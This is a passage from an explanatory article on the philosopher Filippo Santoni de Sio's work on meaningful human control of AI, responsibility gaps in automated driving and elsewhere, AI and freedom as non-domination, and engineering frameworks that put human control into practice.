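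Calvert, Heikoop, Mecacci and van Arem turned the tracing condition into a scoring method. They used a six-point scale to rate how far anyone operates the system, how far humans are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. For each of these four measures they took the highest score any person achieved, and the lowest of the four became the system's overall score. A dual-mode car scored 5 for operation, 4 for involvement and 2 for each kind of understanding, so its overall score was 2.

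Taken literally, this method can miss the gap that tracing is meant to reveal. Suppose the engineers score 5 for understanding the car and 1 for understanding their responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The car then gets 5 on both questions. But tracing requires at least one person with both kinds of understanding, and here nobody has both.

The behavioural research was less encouraging for partial automation. Eleven Dutch driving examiners told the team that nobody took responsibility for making sure drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. They also thought that monitoring automation should not be a key part of driving, because it takes long training and a temperament that not everyone has. The pandemic then prevented a large simulator study of how people with different personalities take back control.

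### Milan and Brussels

Santoni de Sio has also been an adjunct professor in the ethics of transportation at the Politecnico di Milano since 2017, according to a Knowledge4Innovation profile. He became an associate professor at Delft by about 2020, though TU Delft's profile does not give the date of his promotion.

In June 2019 TU Delft's *News & Events* announced that Santoni de Sio had joined a new European Commission expert group on driverless mobility as a member and rapporteur. The report by the group's 14 experts, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), makes 20 recommendations on road safety, data ethics and responsibility. The experts ask policymakers, manufacturers and researchers to work out what each party is obliged to do and to promote a "culture of responsibility" that helps people do it. They also call for someone to be able to explain a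 vehicle's behaviour, and for fair ways to assign blame and compensate victims. Santoni de Sio (2021) regrouped all 20 recommendations under eight themes, including human control, freedom and road justice, which he presented as the first topics for a new ethics of transportation.

### Matthias's dilemma and the four gaps

These recommendations treat obligation, explanation and blame as separate matters, as does the best-known paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote together. They thank the expert group, particularly John Danaher and Karolina Zawieska, for helping to develop some of the paper's ideas.

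The paper starts from an argument Andreas Matthias made in 2004. People can be responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Machines that keep learning while in use behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can foresee or control. Society must therefore either accept that nobody is responsible for what such machines do, or do without them.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that machine learning is only one of their causes. They revise Hart's list of the senses of responsibility and ask how AI threatens each sense on the new list.

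Matthias's gap concerns culpability, or being open to blame. In an avoidable crash involving an automated car, the driver may have relied on a system that one company built, a second programmed and a third trained on data from thousands of other drivers. One public agency may have set the standards and another licensed the driver. Each may have contributed to the crash and still have a good excuse, because nobody could have predicted or prevented it alone. Large bureaucracies and corporations caused the same difficulty long before AI, and political theorists call it the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will go without compensation, and that angry people will look for a scapegoat.

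Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, at least in some circumstances. Friends often ask each other for such explanations without meaning to blame anyone. A doctor who uses a deep-learning system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why she reached it, and the system's designers may not fully know either. This accountability gap can exist even when the diagnosis is correct.

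Public accountability is the corresponding duty of public officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Civil servants who dealt with citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. When a government relies on software, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that do not answer to voters. The paper cites Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. Commercial secrecy and outsourcing can produce this gap even if the software is simple.

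Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain goals and values that a society shares, and to prevent harm. Some engineers and managers look only at the technical benefits of AI. The paper's example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. Others know their duty but cannot fulfil it. Soldiers, for example, may understand the laws of war but have too little training with a new weapon, or be unable to resist pressure from superiors to misuse it.

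### Fatalists, deflationists and solutionists

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist because he treats the gap as new and impossible to close. They reply that a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for that decision if the weapon unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. By the same reasoning, Hart's captain is responsible for a wreck he was too drunk to prevent. The argument works only if someone knew about the danger and could have kept the machine out of use. If everyone had good evidence that a system was safe and it then learned to do something dangerous, Matthias's dilemma remains.

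Deflationists think the responsibility gap is neither new nor a great problem. Some would simply accept it in return for fewer deaths. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a more careful argument. They say that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would accept such failures in intelligent machines too, if the machines reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible.

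Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while lawyers still disagree about what is reasonable for systems whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together. A standard of technical feasibility would also leave the decision largely to engineers. They compare this with medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' views of good practice. Simpson and Müller could answer that bridges were once new too, and that standards take time to develop. The disagreement is then mainly about who should set the standards, and here the medical comparison favours Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

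They use "solutionism" for the belief that a new technique or law can solve the whole problem. AI that can explain its decisions would help, but an explanation may come only after the accident and make sense only to a few specialists. Culpability also doesn't always depend on an explanation, since a commander can be culpable for using a weapon that he knows nobody can explain. They also consider legal remedies such as no-fault compensation and legal personhood for machines, but these determine who pays, not who acted wrongly. Courts also seldom punish risky conduct that has caused no provable harm, and a fine may not deter a rich company.

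Their own remedy is to design organisations as well as machines for meaningful human control. They illustrate it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the proximity scale to identify others whose more distant goals shaped what the car did. Uber chose to use public roads to test features that were not yet safe, and Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that both seem partly to blame and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation. They do not say how to divide the blame among the operator, Uber and the authorities, which a court or an inquiry would need to know.

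### Is the worry justified?

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, a more optimistic paper from 2022, challenges anyone who worries about such gaps to explain more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. The paper argues that the cases become unclear under a plausible constraint on when gaps can arise. It also rejects what it takes to be the two most important reasons for thinking gaps are bad, which concern their consequences and violations of the rules for conduct in war.

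Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more precise than Matthias because they define each gap separately and identify its causes. Their claims about the gaps' consequences are easier to challenge. They offer no evidence that designers or drivers take less care when blame is unlikely, and a no-fault scheme could compensate victims without blaming anyone. Their argument about accountability is stronger because the harm does not depend on a prediction about behaviour. For example, a patient whose doctor cannot explain a diagnosis has already lost something.

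In 2025 Veluwenkamp argued that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposed replacing it with two narrower ones. Roughly, an epistemic gap exists when people cannot tell who is responsible, and a normative gap exists when nobody is responsible although somebody should be. Defining a responsibility gap as a case where it is "difficult or impossible" to hold someone responsible tends to mix the two. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators can close an epistemic gap by finding out who decided what. But if everyone involved has a valid excuse, no investigation will identify a culprit, and the remedy has to come earlier, in how people design and test the cars.

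The manager who ignores privacy does not fit either concept well, because she has a duty and neglects it, and other people can discover this and blame her. Her case is better described as a failure to meet a responsibility than as a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still have good reason to care about it, because a company that waits until someone can be blamed has already let the harm happen.

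## The politics of AI and the move to Eindhoven, 2022 to 2026

From about 2020 Santoni de Sio wrote and spoke more about who holds power over a technology, as well as who is responsible for it. An employer can avoid every responsibility gap and still have too much power over its staff. Suppose a warehouse manager monitors workers with software that she understands well. She can change its targets whenever she likes, and she accepts the blame for what it does. If her reasons are the ones that count, the software meets the tracking and tracing conditions, but this does not make the workers any freer.

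### Robots, platforms and free choice

In 2020 the journalist Sigal Samuel asked him about companion robots for lonely old people. He told her that people who can choose freely may legitimately prefer a robot's company to other people's (*You can buy a robot to keep your lonely grandparents company*, Vox). But the choice must not simply result from market forces, such as companies promoting addictively entertaining robots, or from other economic and social pressures. He asked whether the freedom people often credit to technology, that of having more choices, was shallow and hid "the closing of opportunities". His condition is hard to apply, because companies promote nearly everything people buy, and he did not say how much pressure makes a choice unfree.

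The philosopher Shannon Vallor went further, telling Samuel that a technology that drew people into "a bubble of self-absorption" would not be good even if they chose it. She also criticised giving routine tasks to robots and emotional ones to people, a division that Santoni de Sio's nature-of-activities approach seems to support. Carers recover from intense conversations by doing mindless work, and a robot that took over that work would leave them no rest. This is a good objection to an approach that looks at one activity at a time, because the harm comes from how the activities add up over a working day.

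Santoni de Sio (2021) reviewed *AI Ethics*, an introduction by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and complained that it said too little about where big technology companies' power comes from. He traced that power to the design of the infrastructures through which companies such as Google and Facebook collect personal data, and to their monopolistic character. He thought it wrong that these companies manipulate and exploit their users, but also saw this as a symptom of a deeper problem, the lack of effective economic, legal, political or social control over them.

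The review also touches on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In *The future of work*, written with Almeida and van den Hoven, he argued that society should go beyond using such payments to compensate people who lose out when AI changes their work. He wanted society to judge, inclusively and deliberately, how AI develops. A payment alone would not give displaced workers any influence over which jobs companies automate. Supporters of a basic income can reply that it gives workers some power, since an employer has less hold over someone who can afford to quit.

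He applied the argument to his own workplace in an autumn 2023 interview for *Humans of TU Delft*, a series in the university's news outlet, Delta. He said that the more people use certain tools, the more power their makers gain over them. Lecturers in the ethics of technology teach students to be critical of technology, then prepare their classes with Microsoft Teams or Google Drive. He called this "a sort of colonisation" of universities by private companies' views. He suspected that universities choose these products because they are cheap or quick to set up, and he wanted to hear from colleagues who had tried others. In his view, individual critical thinking would not be enough, because a lecturer may have no real alternative.

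In the interview, Santoni de Sio's claim about power is easier to defend than his claim that Teams spreads a company's views. He gave no evidence that Teams changes what lecturers teach, which the second claim would need. But a university that keeps all its files and meetings on one company's platform depends on that company, which could raise its prices or change its terms.

### *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*

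*Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, published by Routledge in March 2024, brings these ideas together. Santoni de Sio identifies three major risks. AI gives employers new ways to control their workers, and so to dominate and exploit them. It may weaken people's ability to stay in control of their decisions and responsible for them, which threatens free will and moral responsibility. And it may help governments and technology companies steer political debate. He argues that people can still promote freedom if they design AI to support workers' freedom, human control and democratic participation.

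A central idea of the book is freedom as non-domination, according to *Book Launch* (2024), an announcement by Mondai, the Delft AI centre that hosted the event. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, contrasts this kind of freedom with freedom as non-interference. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference, but Pettit considers him unfree the whole time, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave could not stop him. By the same reasoning, a courier is unfree if a delivery company can cut his shifts through its app without giving a reason, even in a week when it gives him all the work he wants.

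This conception explains why dependence on a platform could matter before its owner has done anything wrong. It also fits the work of the discussants at the launch. Cristina Zaga of Twente works on justice and care in the use of robots, and Uğur Aytaç of Utrecht studies power and domination, including on digital platforms.

The book's table of contents shows how far the subject had widened. Chapters on responsibility gaps and meaningful human control now form the third of four parts, and a new chapter covers the social dimensions of that control. The third part follows chapters on "algorithmic domination", the exploitation of internet users, and good work in a pluralistic society. In the review of Coeckelbergh, Santoni de Sio had already called attention to users' unpaid "digital labour", which produces the data and content that technology companies turn into profit. The last part, on democracy,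 covers deliberation and experimentation, then postcolonial design and "more-than-human" design, which takes account of other living things as well as people.

This programme faces two difficulties. The first is that the risks threaten different kinds of freedom. A passenger in a well-regulated driverless car has given up control without being dominated by anyone, while the warehouse workers are dominated through a system that is under very good control. Measures that reduce one problem may therefore not help with the other, or may make it worse. For example, if a company gives its managers a clearer view of the software and more authority to adjust it, human control increases, but so does the managers' power over the staff.

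The other difficulty is that value-sensitive design, the proposed remedy, works best when the people who commission a technology want it to respect certain values, or when someone can force them to accept those values. In his review, Santoni de Sio himself wrote that concrete action towards ethical AI is unlikely if technological and data power is concentrated in a few hands. An employer who profits from close surveillance has little reason to buy software that protects workers from it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the chapters on democracy, because only workers, voters or regulators with some power of their own could insist on a better design. One of those chapters is partly about "anti-power", a term Pettit has used for what protects people from domination.

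### Superintelligence

Santoni de Sio has written only briefly about superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people. In the Coeckelbergh review he praised the book's treatment of the subject and agreed that worries about it were ethically irrelevant for the time being, since nothing like general AI seemed close, and not very original, since John von Neumann had raised similar ones in the 1950s.

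The first of these reasons was a judgement about the AI of 2021, and AI has since progressed so rapidly that this judgement no longer supports the conclusion. The point about originality never supported it, because an old worry can be correct. He and five colleagues were more cautious in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). They call the scenarios of conscious machines taking over "speculative", but credit researchers who work on controlling superintelligent systems with relevant advances. They add that problems of control already exist with today's systems. Neither text sets out a developed view of the risks from advanced AI.

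### The research handbook

That passage comes from the opening chapter of the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Edward Elgar, 2024). Santoni de Sio edited it with Mecacci, van den Hoven, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso of Cagliari, and two Delft researchers, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and David Abbink, who work on interactive intelligence and human–robot interaction. The chapters cover philosophy, law and engineering, with an interdisciplinary final part, and they apply meaningful human control to transport, decision support, care and weapons. The editors did not try to settle on one definition.

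In their introduction, Abbink and colleagues connect meaningful human control with two much older worries: that determinism seems to threaten moral responsibility, which Santoni de Sio worked on in Turin, and that technology may determine how societies develop, regardless of what people want. The editors say that meaningful human control therefore expresses both a moral and a political ideal. The moral ideal is that individuals should remain in control and responsible within complex systems, and the political ideal is that society should keep some control over technological development. The warehouse manager's control of the software satisfies the moral ideal, at least for herself, but does not advance the political one.

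Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had argued that lawmakers cannot just name someone to answer for a machine. Abbink and colleagues add that the law should first define control by independent criteria and then attach responsibility to it, though general legal principles may influence the choice of criteria. They also note that after the Uber crash in Tempe the courts held only the operator liable, although US accident investigators named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause.

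The editors also warn against overrating control. A human at the wheel can make a journey more dangerous, since an automated car never drives drunk. Ezio Di Nucci, who wrote with Santoni de Sio about the sleepwalker, has a chapter on whether there can be too much control.

### What engineers made of the theory

Tracking and tracing specify what a system should achieve, but not what engineers should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap with four properties that a development team could work on. Van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp were among the paper's thirteen authors, but Santoni de Sio was not. One of its two examples is an invented hiring system. Applicants record video interviews, and software uses their facial expressions, words and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on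 current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither employer nor applicant learns how the software reached a score.

The team would begin by defining a "moral operational design domain". Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what the system ought to do. People can injure someone with a hammer, for example, but they ought to use it on nails. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants may want a say in how they present themselves. Engineers can enforce physical limits, such as confining a drone to a certain area. The team admits that moral limits are harder to enforce and will stay blurred, because people disagree about them.

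People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver thinks the software is in control but the software is set up to leave control to the driver. In hiring, everyone involved needs to mean roughly the same thing by "teamwork".

The next property concerns the people who are supposed to step in. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems, which one can write as

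responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who approves the software's recommendations without assessing the candidates has full authority over who gets the job, but needs time, training and information about the scores to use it well.

Finally, the team has to link the system's actions to human decisions. People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions behind any outcome. Developers therefore have to log these decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they think that without it nobody could check whether a system meets that condition.

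Checking the hiring system for these properties would reveal many of its faults, including its unexplained scores. It would be less help to a rejected applicant who objects to the whole procedure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want an inclusive process for setting the moral limits, and accept that people may decide not to use AI at all in some contexts. But the employer pays for the system and can ignore what applicants say, unless a law or a union prevents it.

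Simeon Calvert, the traffic engineer from the Delft driving project, argues in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) that researchers have produced so many versions of the idea that its applications are diverging. He compares work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and finds that practical progress has stalled in defence. Surgical robots raise fewer problems of direct control because they usually copy a surgeon's movements.

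Calvert derives nine principles, including tracking, tracing and the distinction between close and distant influence, which comes from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale. He then arranges everyone who can affect a machine by their distance from it. The machine and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Designers, trainers and the machine's surroundings come next, followed by regulators and society.

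He also describes how control can improve after a machine is in use. Users and learning software get better through experience, which he calls implicit proximal updating. In explicit distal updating, someone further away makes a deliberate change, such as when a manufacturer revises the software or a regulator requires new training after an accident. This addition is useful because a car that meets the tracing condition when sold may fail it after an update its driver does not understand. Calvert also recommends redundancy, meaning backups for when control fails, which he says the theory had lacked.

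Calvert's framework is stronger on tracing than on tracking. It helps a team identify who can influence a machine and what those people need to know, but Calvert says the human reasons a machine should follow still need defining and validating for each system. He also leaves aside the complex ways in which a society forms its values and puts pressure on governments and companies, subjects that Santoni de Sio had by then made central to his own work.

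### Eindhoven

Santoni de Sio left Delft for his chair at Eindhoven in 2024, probably in the second half of the year, since Mondai still introduced him as an associate professor at Delft for the book launch on 11 June. He remains on the management team of 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the four Dutch technical universities, on which he also served while at Delft. The centre's member page lists his Eindhoven post but still gives his old Delft faculty, Technology, Policy and Management. Routledge published a paperback of *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* in August 2025.

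His newest subject, the politics of aesthetics, comes from his life outside the university, where he performs as an amateur singer-songwriter and actor. He took it up recently, according to his profile at Eindhoven University of Technology, and wants to know how the arts, especially the performing arts, can encourage students and other people to engage with ethics and politics. The book already has a chapter on designing for "aesthetic engagement" as a way to expand democracy. He had also told Delta that teaching students to think critically as individuals may not be enough. The new work bears on that problem because people usually make and watch theatre together.
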